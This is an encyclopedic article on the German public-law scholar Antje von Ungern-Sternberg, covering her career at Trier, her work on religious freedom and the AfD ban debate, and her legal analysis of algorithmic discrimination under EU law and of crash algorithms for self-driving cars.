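# Antje von Ungern-Sternberg: career and work on digital law and artificial intelligence

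## Legal training, early posts and the chair at Trier

Antje von Ungern-Sternberg (born 1974) is a German scholar of public law. She has held a chair at the University of Trier since March 2017 and has also been a director of what is now the university's Institute for Digital Law Trier (IRDT) since January 2019. Public law is the law that binds the state. It includes constitutional and administrative law and, in German faculties, usually European and international law. Many legal disputes about artificial intelligence fall within it. For example, whether the police may leave enforcement to software concerns the limits of state power, whether a risk score may count against someone because of the group they belong to concerns equality, and rules for online platforms affect freedom of speech. Von Ungern-Sternberg worked on older questions of public law before turning to these. The University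 of Trier's *Research areas* page lists digitalization last among her chair's four fields, after the constitutional law on religion, fundamental and human rights, and democracy.

### Studies and first posts

Most of the dates here come from two University of Trier documents, the *Curriculum Vitae Prof. Dr. Antje von Ungern-Sternberg*, which runs to October 2024, and its fuller German counterpart, the *Lebenslauf Prof. Dr. Antje von Ungern-Sternberg*. She studied law alongside history from September 1993 to February 2001, at Freiburg, Münster, Cambridge and Paris IV (the Sorbonne). Her history studies led to a French *maîtrise* in September 2000 and a Magister Artium, then the German equivalent of a master's degree, at Münster in February 2001. In 2005 she published an essay on political banquets under the Directory, France's government in the late 1790s.

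German lawyers qualify by passing two state examinations. A public examination office sets the first, which comes at the end of university study and matters far more to a career than any university certificate. Candidates then complete about two years of paid practical training in courts, public offices and law firms before taking the second, which qualifies them to be judges, prosecutors or attorneys. Von Ungern-Sternberg passed the first examination in February 1999 and the second in October 2003. During her training, she worked at the European Commission's directorate for enlargement from October 2002 to January 2003. This position is listed as "Detached National Expert" in her English CV and as a trainee's placement in the German one. In 1999 she co-edited a guide to preparing for the first examination, and a year later she wrote a short article on passing it without the commercial cram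 courses that many candidates use.

From October 2003 to May 2008 she was a research fellow at a chair of public law in Münster. She also worked as a research assistant to Justice Udo Di Fabio at the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe from December 2006 to December 2008. From May 2008 to March 2011 she held a fixed-term civil-service post at Münster, attached to the university's research cluster "Religion and Politics".

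The court upholds the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949. The Basic Law begins with a list of fundamental rights. The first is human dignity, which German courts hold that no competing interest can outweigh. People who believe the state has violated their rights can take a complaint to the court in Karlsruhe, normally after other courts have rejected their case, and the justices can strike down acts of parliament. Assistants prepare files and draft opinions for the justices. Some of von Ungern-Sternberg's later writing stems from this period. The University of Trier's *Publikationsverzeichnis Prof. Dr. Antje von Ungern-Sternberg* (2025) lists a talk she gave to the court's assistants in November 2008 on the normative force of precedents. In 2013 she published a 59-page article on the court's own precedents, and she now writes the commentary on the statutory provision that makes its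 decisions binding.

### The doctoral thesis on religious freedom

She took her doctorate at Münster in December 2007 under the international lawyer Stefan Kadelbach. Her thesis, which came out in 2008 as *Religionsfreiheit in Europa*, compares how Britain, France and Germany protect the free exercise of religion, with particular attention to the European Convention on Human Rights. Nearly all European states have joined this treaty, which the European Court of Human Rights enforces.

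Her book *Religionsfreiheit in Europa* is about the individual believer, and it discusses the rights of churches as organisations and their claims to state support only where these affect that person. The most detailed account of the book is a 2010 review of the same title by Hans Michael Heinig. She sorted religious conduct into four types: worship and ritual; passing on the faith; obeying duties that the believer feels to be compelling, such as refusing military service; and following other religious customs in daily life. She asked how strongly each legal system protects each type and where the limits lie, first against the state and then in private law, mainly at work. D. Zacharias, in the *Buchbesprechungen* (2009), the review pages of a Heidelberg journal of international law, listed some of the cases under worship, such as processions, church bells, burial rites and the ritual use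 of cannabis.

The cases raise the general questions of whether the law protects only what a believer feels bound to do or tradition as well, and whether an individual's faith counts when it departs from the community's teaching. They also raise the question of what happens when parliament passes a general law without considering religion or intending to discriminate, but the law burdens one group of believers. Her work on algorithms also deals with neutral rules that have uneven effects.

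According to Heinig's summary, her main finding was that the three countries face much the same problems, even in detail, although their starting points are very different: Britain has an established church, France is strictly secular, and the German state cooperates with religious communities on an equal footing. Their solutions differ, sometimes in principle and sometimes only in nuance. On this account, the balance in Europe between common minimum standards and national variety is precarious.

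The university counts twelve reviews, including one in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* by Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a former justice of the Constitutional Court. Zacharias found the treatment detailed and knowledgeable. Heinig admired the four-part scheme and the number of decisions she had worked through, but had two serious criticisms. The first was that Britain and France may be a poor basis for finding a common European standard, because they are unusual in how far they let courts hold parliament to fundamental rights. The second was that she kept to legal texts and judgments, so the reader learns which solution each country chose but much less about why. Heinig also found that she seldom criticised these sources pointedly and was too lenient with the Strasbourg court in particular.

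Heinig had a stake in that last point because he ran the Protestant Church's institute for church law and feared that Strasbourg would impose one model of religious law on the whole continent. He ended by making his own argument against this from her evidence. The complaint about the missing "why" is harder to dismiss, since a legislator cannot tell from a comparison of outcomes alone which solution to copy. He also noted an important secondary theme in her chapters, the use of anti-discrimination law to protect believers, for which Britain provided plenty of material. He wanted more on how such law can backfire, and cited a French dispute in which the equality authority held that a private nursery had to accept a fully veiled member of staff.

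### Habilitation, interim posts and the call to Trier

In April 2011 von Ungern-Sternberg moved to a research post at the chair of public law and public international law at the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich. She completed her habilitation there in June 2015. This German post-doctoral qualification, which traditionally opens the way to a professorship, requires a second major thesis on a clearly different subject from the first and a lecture before the faculty, which then confirms the fields the candidate may teach. Her fields were German and foreign public law, international law, European law and the law on religion. Christian Walter, with whom she had written on headscarf bans in 2008, supervised the thesis. Her lecture was on unequal treatment based on statistics.

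Her habilitation thesis, on democracy and international law, examined what gives law its democratic legitimacy, both when a national parliament makes it and when it comes about internationally. Citizens elect a parliament and can vote it out, but governments negotiate treaties, and international courts develop those treaties further through interpretation. Her shorter pieces from these years address the same problem. In 2012 she discussed the Constitutional Court's judgment on the euro rescue package under the title "Parliaments – fig leaf or heartbeat of democracy?". In 2013 she critically assessed the Strasbourg court's consensus method against the domestic principle of democracy. Under this method, the judges look at how far European states already agree before they decide what the convention requires. The thesis was still listed as a 488-page manuscript in the November 2025 publication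 list, ten years after the habilitation, and so it has had far less public scrutiny than the doctorate.

Von Ungern-Sternberg began working as an interim professor before she completed the qualification. An interim professor (the post is called a *Lehrstuhlvertretung* in German) fills a vacant chair for a semester or more, including its teaching and examining, while the university looks for a permanent holder. Between April 2014 and March 2017 she did this at Münster, Potsdam, Göttingen, Hannover and Jena. According to the university's dates, she also held the Munich post until March 2017 and was promoted in May 2016.

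In September 2016 Trier offered her a professorship at W3, the highest pay grade. Such an offer, known in German as a *Ruf* ("call"), goes to the candidate the university has chosen after a competition, who negotiates over salary and staff before accepting or declining. She took up the post in March 2017. It is the *Lehrstuhl für deutsches und ausländisches öffentliches Recht, Staatskirchenrecht und Völkerrecht*, the Chair of German and Foreign Public Law, Law on Religion and Public International Law. Although the title does not mention technology, her inaugural lecture in July 2018 was on human autonomy in the age of digitalization.

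She was vice dean of the law faculty and managing director of the IRDT from April 2022 to March 2023, then dean of the faculty from April 2023 to October 2024. In August 2023, the Leibniz University of Hannover offered her a W3 chair in public law with an international focus, as successor to Volker Epping, but she declined. German professors list such offers on their CVs even when they turn them down, because an offer from another university counts as a mark of standing. She still held the Trier chair in autumn 2026.

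### Constitutional law outside technology

Von Ungern-Sternberg has remained a general constitutional lawyer. Since November 2018 she has been a director of Trier's Institute for Legal Policy, which helps to run the Bitburger Gespräche, a long-standing conference series on law and politics, and also holds colloquia and produces its own podcast. In 2019 she examined proposals to make parties nominate equal numbers of women and men. She argued in the title of one piece that such a law would require an amendment to the Basic Law. In 2025 she wrote on constituency winners who do not receive a seat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, and on whether a parliament may refuse to pay staff who oppose the constitution. She is also one of five editors of a forthcoming volume for the Constitutional Court's 75th anniversary.

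In November 2024 she joined the debate over whether to ban the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). A group of 113 members of the Bundestag had tabled a motion (*Drucksache 20/13750*) to ask the Constitutional Court to declare the party unconstitutional and confiscate its assets or, failing that, to cut off its state funding. On 27 November seventeen law professors, including von Ungern-Sternberg as director of the Institute for Legal Policy, sent two parliamentary committees an unsolicited opinion. In the opinion, *Rechtswissenschaftliche Stellungnahme zu einem Parteiverbotsverfahren gegen die »Alternative für Deutschland« (AfD)* (von Arnauld, Fischer-Lescano and colleagues, 2024), they took the view that ban proceedings had a prospect of success.

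Under Article 21 of the Basic Law, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' conduct show that it sets out to impair or abolish the "free democratic basic order". Only the Constitutional Court can make that finding, by a two-thirds majority of the senate hearing the case, and only the Bundestag, the Bundesrat (the chamber of the federal states) or the federal government can apply for it. In 2017, in a case about the neo-Nazi NPD, the court limited the protected order to human dignity, democracy and the core of the rule of law. It also required that the party work towards its goal according to a plan, even if only by lawful means, and that success be at least possible. The NPD was too weak to meet the last requirement, so the court did not ban it.

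The signatories put most weight on dignity. They argued that the AfD defines the German people by unchangeable cultural descent and so ranks citizens from immigrant families below others. In their view, a party may demand tight limits on immigration and naturalisation, but it may not base its programme on an ethnic idea of the nation. They added that the AfD systematically discredits parliament and the press, and that its leaders favour ambiguous remarks that are deniable individually but clear in meaning when taken together. As for the chance of success, the party was polling at about 20 per cent nationally.

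They also answered the usual objections. They argued that cutting the party's funding, which some critics preferred to a ban, is a milder sanction for parties too insignificant to ban, and that nobody thinks the AfD is that insignificant. They answered the objection that a ban does not change what voters believe by saying that this is not its purpose. A ban, they argued, removes the party's organisation, money and seats, which allows some years to win people back. They held that the three bodies that can apply for a ban have a political responsibility to do so when one appears necessary. The appended collection of quotations was only a sample, and they conceded it could not replace the full documentation the court would need.

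Other lawyers are less sure. Koch (2026), in *Parteiverbot und „politisches Ermessen“ am Beispiel der AfD*, thinks the outcome cannot be predicted with certainty, given how closely the court examined the evidence against the NPD. The signatories had relied on earlier judgments against the AfD, including one from the Cologne Administrative Court, and expected the domestic intelligence agency to classify the whole party as extremist soon. In February 2026 the same Cologne court provisionally barred the agency from treating that classification as confirmed, as the party-law journal MIP (2026) reports. The order does not decide the test under Article 21, but it makes the signatories' confidence harder to share. Parliament had still not agreed on an application on 25 June 2026, when the leaders of the Green group, Dröge and Haßelmann (2026), again asked the other parties for talks on a joint motion.

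## From religious freedom to algorithmic discrimination

Von Ungern-Sternberg came to artificial intelligence partly through discrimination law. This law protects people from direct discrimination, which means being treated worse because of a characteristic such as sex, ethnic origin, religion or age. It also protects them from indirect discrimination, which arises when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies the rule can justify it.

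### Headscarves, suspects and statistics

The University of Trier lists two 2008 articles by von Ungern-Sternberg and Christian Walter on headscarf bans for teachers. They described North Rhine-Westphalia's ban as unconstitutional in the title of one, and tested such bans against anti-discrimination law in the other. In 2009, she and Kira Heyden criticised the European Court of Human Rights' new case law on discrimination in an article whose title translates as "A ban on discrimination is not a duty to promote".

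In her habilitation lecture on 25 June 2015, von Ungern-Sternberg examined whether unequal treatment based on statistics is compatible with European anti-discrimination law. Lawyers and economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for treating a person differently because of an average or correlation in their group. An insurer does this when it charges every young driver more because young drivers have more accidents on average.

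She then applied the idea to counter-terrorism, in a talk at Regensburg in November 2016 and in a chapter, *Religious Profiling, Statistical Discrimination and the Fight against Terrorism* (2017), which appeared in a book in 2018. Religious profiling means that police or border officers pay more attention to people of one faith because they assume a statistical link with terrorism. She argued that human rights law requires a justification whenever religion counts against someone, even as one factor among many in a suspect's profile. Fighting terrorism is a legitimate aim, so profiling is not always unlawful, but she would allow it only in narrow circumstances, typically when officers work from a description of a particular suspect.

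Von Ungern-Sternberg's inaugural lecture in July 2018 was about human autonomy, a broader subject than algorithmic discrimination. By February 2020 she was giving talks on that narrower topic, and in 2022 she published two long chapters on it, one in German and one in English.

Von Ungern-Sternberg herself connects part of her work on religion to algorithmic discrimination. Her English chapter *Discriminatory AI and the Law* (2022) cites the religious profiling chapter three times, once for the view that classifying people by race or religion does too much harm to be generally acceptable, even where the correlation is real. It also draws on *Bougnaoui*, a headscarf case on which she had written a comment in 2017. The EU's Court of Justice held in that case that an employer cannot rely on customers' wishes to justify discrimination against staff, and she would apply the same reasoning to customer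 preferences that an algorithm predicts. The longer connection, from the 2008 articles through the 2015 lecture, is an inference from titles and dates.

### How profiling produces unequal treatment

Profiling means predicting something about a person from data about that person and others. A developer collects training data and builds a model, and a bank, employer or public authority applies it to someone new. Von Ungern-Sternberg separates this prediction from the decision that follows, such as refusing a loan, because different laws govern them. Data protection law covers collecting personal data and scoring a particular person, but usually not building the model, because developers can do that with anonymous data. Discrimination law covers the decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

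She gives two overlapping causes of unequal results, one of which is correlation. An employer who cannot tell which of two applicants is more productive may choose the younger because youth correlates with productivity. This is more rational than disliking older people, but the employer is still judging the older applicant by a group average that may not describe them at all.

The other cause is bias in the method, which can enter at several points:

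- **Sampling.** If police stop people of colour more often, they detect more offences among them, and the resulting data exaggerate the link between race and crime. Lenders have a related problem, since they only find out whether the people they accepted repay.
- **Labelling.** Some training data are human judgments. She cites research on German state law examinations, in which women and immigrant students received lower grades.
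- **Choice of variables.** A car insurer that looks at age but not at driving style makes careful young drivers pay for reckless ones.

Even a well-built model makes errors. When the real risk differs between groups, it is mathematically impossible to give them similar error rates in every respect. Designers must therefore choose who bears which errors, and she points out that legislators could make this choice for them.

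### Direct or indirect?

A developer can easily avoid direct discrimination by removing the protected characteristic from the data, but this may change little because other data can serve as proxies for it. Von Ungern-Sternberg imagines a profile with 250 data points, one of which is gender and another 50 of which are typical of one gender. It is hard to say whether a company that uses this profile is treating women differently or using a neutral method that disadvantages them. If the model is opaque, it may be impossible to find out whether gender decided the outcome.

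Von Ungern-Sternberg suggests treating such cases as indirect discrimination but scrutinising them more strictly than usual. One reason is that a platform that can infer sexual orientation or health from online behaviour does not need to ask about it. This resembles deliberate evasion of the law, which even the narrowest theories of indirect discrimination are meant to prevent. The other reason is that testing an algorithm's outputs is easier than establishing its internal criteria.

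Her proposal is risky for claimants. Indirect discrimination is normally easier to justify than direct discrimination, so they gain only if courts actually apply the stricter scrutiny.

### What can justify it

Either kind of discrimination can be lawful if it is proportionate. Von Ungern-Sternberg uses the three-step test of German constitutional law. A measure with a legitimate aim must be suitable (it helps achieve the aim), necessary (no equally effective and less burdensome alternative exists) and appropriate (its benefits outweigh the harm). Some German scholars object that this test suits restrictions of freedom but not unequal treatment, which is everywhere and mostly harmless. She accepts this objection for the general right to equality. But favouring men over women is plainly harmful, and in such cases she sees good reason to ask about alternatives.

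An example with invented numbers shows how the test works. A bank that does not record ethnicity receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two ethnic groups, A and B, and rejects everyone who has moved house in the past two years. Members of group B move more often, so the bank rejects 300 of them and 100 members of group A. In both groups, 20 per cent of the recent movers would have defaulted, compared with 8 per cent of the other applicants. The bank could have used income and payment history instead.

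| Invented figures | Rule on recent moves | Income and payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected in group A | 100 | 60 |
| Rejected in group B | 300 | 90 |
| Rejected applicants who would have defaulted | 80 | 80 |
| Reliable applicants rejected in group A | 80 | 28 |
| Reliable applicants rejected in group B | 240 | 42 |

The bank has not discriminated directly, but its rule rejects group B three times as often as group A, so it has to justify the rule. The rule is suitable, because recent movers default more often. It is not necessary if the bank already has the income and payment data, because using them would catch the same number of defaulters and turn away far fewer reliable people. If the bank would have to buy the data or inspect applicants' accounts, the alternative would cost the bank money or intrude on applicants' privacy, and the rule would have to be assessed at the third step.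 Even the better method rejects group B one and a half times as often as group A. On von Ungern-Sternberg's approach, the bank would have to justify that gap too, though it could do so much more easily.

Von Ungern-Sternberg distinguishes three harms to be weighed. "Decision harm" is the refusal, higher price or police check itself. "Error harm" falls on people for whom the prediction is wrong, such as the 240 reliable applicants in group B. "Attribution harm" comes from linking a whole group with something negative, such as crime, and is worse when others can see it, as with police stops in the street.

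She also lists ways to reduce these harms. A finer profile affects fewer people. A blood service worried about HIV, for example, could exclude only men whose behaviour puts them at high risk instead of all gay men. It could also test every donation. Tax offices can pick returns at random, which burdens everyone equally and makes the selection hard to game. But finer profiles need more personal data and testing everybody costs money, so her test often requires a judgment about how much effort the law can reasonably expect.

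She holds public authorities to a stricter standard than private companies, which have freedom of contract. In her view, direct discrimination on grounds of race can hardly ever be justified.

### What she demands of the statistical method

In 2019, the technology and law scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt called for a "right to reasonable inferences", because data protection law gives people little control over the conclusions others draw from their data. Von Ungern-Sternberg replies that such a right already exists for discrimination. Under the proportionality test, a decision based on an invalid prediction fails at the first step, because the prediction does not help to achieve any aim. A decision based on a valid prediction also fails if a less discriminatory method would work as well. The test therefore contains a minimum standard for statistics, although no discrimination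 statute states it in general terms.

Some German laws explicitly require sound statistical methods. The Federal Data Protection Act requires a scientifically recognised mathematical and statistical procedure for certain scores, although lawyers dispute whether that provision is compatible with EU law. The General Equal Treatment Act (AGG), Germany's main anti-discrimination statute, requires insurers to use recognised actuarial principles if they differentiate by age, religion, disability or sexual orientation. However, unlike a nuclear plant or a medicine, a profiling algorithm needed no licence when von Ungern-Sternberg wrote, so any check came after it was put into use.

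Her standard applies only where a decision treats or affects groups differently, so it does not help a person with an absurd score if the model is equally absurd for everyone. She also does not say how accurate a prediction must be or how large a gap between groups may become. She leaves these questions to courts or, preferably, legislators, with the help of computer scientists.

Hacker (2022), a law professor, sets out a simpler rule in lecture slides. A disadvantage that comes from real differences between groups can be justified if the data are close to reality, but one that comes from biased modelling cannot. Von Ungern-Sternberg's test is more lenient about bias because she considers the cost of removing it, and stricter about accurate data because a true correlation may still do too much harm. Hacker's rule would be easier for a company to follow, but hers seems better suited to religious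 profiling, where the main objection does not depend on whether the statistics are right.

### Data protection law and the AI Act

On 8 November 2024 she spoke on AI and discrimination at the University of Würzburg's *29. Würzburger Europarechtstage 2024*, a conference on whether the EU's regulation of AI is fit for the future. The resulting paper, "Discrimination and AI – Answers given by European Digital Law?", has been available since 2025 on SSRN, a repository for research papers. Its title shifts the focus from equality law to the EU's rules on data and technology, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act of 2024, which sets duties according to risk.

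Under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data without the person's consent must show that the processing is necessary for a recognised purpose. Von Ungern-Sternberg had already argued in 2022 that profiling is not necessary if its predictions are invalid or if an equally good method would discriminate less. The GDPR thus leads to much the same standard as discrimination law, and data protection authorities can enforce it with fines.

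The GDPR also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In 2022 she noted that the courts had not yet settled what this covers. The Court of Justice partly settled it in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In February 2025 it held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure actually used to score them. An applicant in the invented example could therefore learn from the explanation that moving house had counted against her, but not that the bank rejects group B three times as often.

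The AI Act imposes duties on developers. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for recruitment and credit scoring. Von Ungern-Sternberg welcomed the Commission's 2021 proposal as "already a good start" because it would have required accuracy, representative data and monitoring for bias. The final text is less strict on data quality, requiring only that data be free of errors "to the best extent possible".

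Kgomosotho (2025), in *Analysing the EU Ai Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, reads the Act as support for existing equality law, because it deals with bias as a technical matter and not with discrimination as such. In the bank example, the Act can oblige a developer to examine the data for bias, but it does not settle whether rejecting 300 people from one group and 100 from the other is lawful. Kgomosotho also points to an exception that allows developers to process sensitive data in order to correct bias. They need such data because comparing results by ethnicity requires knowing or estimating people's ethnicity. Buchheister (2025), in *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, is more critical because the helpful provisions cover only high-risk systems and companies assess the risk category themselves.

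Since February 2025 the Act has banned some practices, including predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Duties for the high-risk systems discussed here were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The rules on bias may therefore not yet bind a bank that refuses someone a loan now.

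### Can anyone prove it?

Critics of relying on existing equality law can accept all of von Ungern-Sternberg's legal reasoning and still object that it will rarely matter, because the people affected will not know that they have a case. Indirect discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, and a rejected applicant sees only their own. The bank has the records but may have no data on ethnicity. A Council of Europe report on AI in public administration lists transparency, access to justice and enforcement among the gaps in the law, and it includes restrictions on data collection in the enforcement gap.

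Under EU law, once claimants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. Getting those facts is difficult, however. Grozdanovski (2025), in *Non-discrimination law, the GDPR, the AI act*, examined how claimants can obtain evidence about an algorithm before a trial and found that access is conditional and often subject to strict procedural requirements. A proposed directive on AI liability might have helped, but the Commission has withdrawn it.

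*The Surprising Impotence of Anti-Discrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025) examines credit scoring and "redundant encoding", in which many harmless-looking data points together reveal a protected characteristic, so that deleting the characteristic itself achieves little. According to the paper, this creates doctrinal and practical problems for anti-discrimination law in both the EU and the United States.

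Von Ungern-Sternberg has a fairly good answer to redundant encoding. If courts treat these cases as indirect discrimination, a claimant does not have to show which variable caused the disadvantage, only that the results disadvantage the group. But her answer works less well as profiles become more refined and overlap less with any protected group. At some point the disadvantage is too diffuse to count, and she concedes that lawyers still have to work out where that point is.

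Von Ungern-Sternberg's answer on proof is much less developed. She calls detecting and proving discrimination a "crucial question" but expressly leaves it out of the 2022 chapter. She also gives critics an argument when she notes that someone who is refused a loan can hardly prove that they would have repaid it. She is right that outputs are easier to test than internal criteria, but this helps only those who can see many outputs. A regulator can demand them and a researcher can sometimes submit test applications, but an individual applicant can do neither on any useful scale.

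The objection therefore holds against a system that depends on individual lawsuits. It is weaker against her claim that the law already prohibits these practices, because she also relies on data protection authorities and anti-discrimination bodies to enforce it. How well they can do so depends on their powers and staff. In Germany, a draft reform of the AGG would set up a conciliation body at the federal anti-discrimination agency. GFF (2026), a civil rights organisation that brings strategic lawsuits, welcomed such measures in April 2026 but complained that the draft does nothing beyond what EU directives require to address the systemic problems in German anti-discrimination law.

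## Self-driving cars and unavoidable accidents

From about 2017 von Ungern-Sternberg also worked on a more extreme kind of unequal treatment, in which software determines in advance who is likely to die in a traffic accident. This software, called a crash algorithm, sets how a vehicle behaves in a dilemma situation, where it can no longer avoid an accident but its behaviour still affects who gets hurt. She discusses such situations and algorithms in *Autonomous Driving* (2017), a handbook chapter that her own publication list dates to 2018, and in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (2019) ("Death by algorithm?"), an article in a Bonn law journal that applies the same ideas to the Basic Law. She published another chapter on the subject with Ralf Michael Gitzen in 2024.

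### Traffic law as software

Much of the handbook chapter concerns ordinary driving. Von Ungern-Sternberg calls a car autonomous if a computer drives it, even if a human has to be ready to take over. Two international treaties, concluded in Geneva in 1949 and Vienna in 1968, require every vehicle to have a driver. Some American scholars thought a computer could be that driver, but she disagreed because the treaties also impose duties that only make sense for people, such as being physically fit to drive. She concluded that the member states would have to amend the treaties. Since July 2022, the Vienna treaty has accepted automated systems that meet certain legal requirements.

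She saw no deeper obstacle, because rules on speed, distance and right of way are precise enough to turn into code. The law of war, by contrast, forbids attacks whose civilian losses would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and she thinks only a human can judge that.

Unusual situations are harder to program. A car that never crosses a solid line would get stuck behind dropped cargo and bring traffic to a standstill. It could learn from human drivers when to break such a rule, but it could also learn from them to speed. Von Ungern-Sternberg would therefore allow this kind of learning only under human supervision, and only if someone can identify and legally justify each exception the car has learned. She would rule out any learning method whose results cannot be explained. Read literally, that would exclude most large neural networks.

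She returned to explanation in *Artificial Agents and General Principles of Law* (2018), an article for the 2017 volume of the *German Yearbook of International Law*. She asks how artificial agents, including cars, weapons, social bots and software that predicts reoffending, affect responsibility, explainability and autonomy. The law can secure responsibility through liability without fault, or by looking for fault among programmers, supervisors and those who set standards. Lawyers also have to decide when someone must be able to explain how a system reached its result, even if the result is reliable. This requirement could apply only to interferences with human rights or, possibly, to every automated decision that affects an individual. Her discussion of autonomy covers privacy, individuality and freedom from manipulation. She adds that artificial agents can also strengthen responsibility,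 explainability and autonomy.

### From a driver's reaction to a general rule

A driver with half a second to react does not apply a rule, and German criminal law can take such an extreme situation into account. The criminal lawyer Hans Welzel devised the standard example in 1951. A runaway goods wagon is about to hit a crowded passenger train, and a railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel argued that the official had acted unlawfully but should be excused. He was really writing about doctors who had taken part in the Nazi "euthanasia" killings and later claimed to have saved other patients by selecting some to die. According to von Ungern-Sternberg, the prevailing view is probably that such an excuse applies only if the people sacrificed were already in the same danger as the people saved, and the three workers were not.

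A programmer cannot rely on this excuse, because courts apply it afterwards to one person who acted under extreme pressure, while engineers write a crash algorithm long before the accident and for many cars. But this also means a legislature can set the rule before anyone is in danger, which was never possible with human drivers.

Having any such rule might still be wrong. Some German and South African lawyers have argued that autonomous weapons violate human dignity because they reduce people to items in a calculation, and the argument could extend to cars. Von Ungern-Sternberg replies that the law already distributes risks of death without violating dignity. Compulsory vaccination carries a tiny risk of killing someone, rules on donor organs determine which patients wait longest, and the United States chose soldiers for Vietnam by lottery. She argues that a society may accept such risks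 for the sake of the benefits if it distributes them fairly, and she applies this reasoning to self-driving cars, which she expects to prevent many deaths.

These examples show that a state can respect dignity and still distribute deadly risks, but they are less helpful on whether a car may steer towards someone. Nobody knows in advance whom a vaccine will harm, and a patient who waits too long for a kidney dies of the disease. A car that turns towards a pedestrian, however, hits a particular person whom its sensors have already detected. Her example of war is closer, since the law of war accepts some civilian deaths, but it is an uncomfortable model for road traffic.

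### Which criteria may count

Von Ungern-Sternberg starts from the principle that a car should protect life before health and health before property. This ranking is not quite absolute, since she asks whether saving a unique cultural site might justify a minor injury.

When a self-driving car can save only one of two people, she rejects any choice based on personal characteristics. In the Moral Machine, a large online survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most participants wanted cars to spare children at the expense of older people. She answers that German courts do not punish the killing of a young person more severely than that of an old one, and that an 18-year-old has the same vote as an 88-year-old despite having to live with the result for much longer. In her handbook chapter, she would leave the choice to a random generator if both options are equally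 deadly.

She does allow age and sex to count in predicting injuries. According to figures she cites, a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in a comparable crash, and a woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age. Ignoring these differences would leave the people most likely to die less well protected. She considers the resulting statistical discrimination justified because it serves to prevent deaths and does not rank lives. In practice, however, the car would steer towards young people more often, because they are more likely to survive, which is nearly the opposite of what the survey's participants wanted.

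Von Ungern-Sternberg also argues that a car may not favour its own passengers when only one of two lives can be saved. In surveys, people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for others, but would rather buy one that protects them. Some lawyers argue that the law cannot force anyone to die for a stranger. She answers that the passenger no longer makes the choice, just as a train passenger has no say in how the train crashes. She rejects the argument that settings favouring passengers would help self-driving cars sell. This part of her case is weaker, because she attributes over 90 per cent of accidents to human error. If equal treatment leads people to keep driving their old cars, it may cause more deaths than it prevents.

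Von Ungern-Sternberg disagrees with most German legal scholars about whether the number of lives at stake may count. They read human dignity as forbidding anyone to weigh lives against each other. Suppose a car is heading for four people crossing the road and could swerve onto the pavement, where it would probably kill one. She thinks the state may prescribe the swerve but does not have to. Emergency doctors also try to save as many people as possible, and courts punish the killing of several people more severely than the killing of one. She argues that everyone's life still has equal value, because chance places a person in the larger or the smaller group.

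### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

The main obstacle to this view is a decision of the Federal Constitutional Court. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the hijacking of a small plane over Frankfurt in January 2003, parliament passed an Aviation Security Act. It allowed the defence minister to order the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use to kill people, if nothing else could avert the danger. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the court declared the provision void because the Basic Law does not let the federation use military weapons in disaster relief, and because shooting down an aircraft with innocent people on board violates their right to life in conjunction with human dignity.

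The court held that every life has equal value and that dignity does not depend on how long someone still has to live, so the fact that the passengers would probably have died anyway did not justify killing them. Killing them to save others meant that they were, in the English translation that von Ungern-Sternberg quotes, "treated as objects and at the same time deprived of their rights". The court had no such objection to shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board, because this holds them responsible for their own choices.

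She criticises the ruling, arguing that letting events take their course is also a decision, at the expense of the people on the ground. She also distinguishes it from the case of self-driving cars, because shooting down a plane directly takes the lives of those on board, whereas a crash rule distributes the risks of driving to protect as many people as possible. The state has a duty to protect life and wide discretion in how to do so. She also draws on the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who argue that a rule for minimising deaths respects everyone's interests if it lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who the victims will be.

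But the aviation law was also a general rule that parliament made before anyone knew the victims. The people who challenged it were frequent flyers who faced only a risk of being hijacked, and someone who flew often but worked in a skyscraper might have been safer under it. The court still struck it down, so the argument about everyone's risk is not enough on its own to support her case. Her case depends mainly on the distinction between killing people and distributing risks, which is least convincing when death is almost certain. In one respect, the pedestrian on the pavement even has a stronger complaint than the hijacked passengers, because the pedestrian was in no danger until the car turned.

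### When the outcome is only probable

Self-driving cars will seldom have to choose between two near-certain deaths. Von Ungern-Sternberg points out that a crash algorithm works with probabilities, such as a 55 per cent chance that a pedestrian dies. This makes her distinction more plausible but the rule harder to write.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car can steer either towards five people, who would each face a 20 per cent risk of death, or towards one person, who would face a 70 per cent risk. The expected number of deaths is 1.0 on the first path (five times 0.2) and 0.7 on the second. A rule that minimises expected deaths therefore sends the car towards the one person, while a rule that limits the highest risk to any individual sends it towards the five.

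| Rule (invented example) | Where the car goes | Expected deaths | Highest individual risk before the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | Towards the one | 0.7 | 70% |
| Limit the highest individual risk | Towards the five | 1.0 | 20% |
| Toss a fair coin | Either way | 0.85 | 35% |
| Use a lottery that gives all six the same risk | Towards the five in 7 of 9 cases | 0.93 | About 16% |

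"Save as many as possible" favours the first rule, but the lone pedestrian could fairly object to bearing a 70 per cent risk so that the others each avoid a 20 per cent risk. The example also complicates her claim that random choice gives everyone the same risk of death. A fair coin does this only if both paths are equally dangerous. Here it would give the lone pedestrian a 35 per cent risk and each of the others a 10 per cent risk. Only a weighted lottery would make the risks equal.

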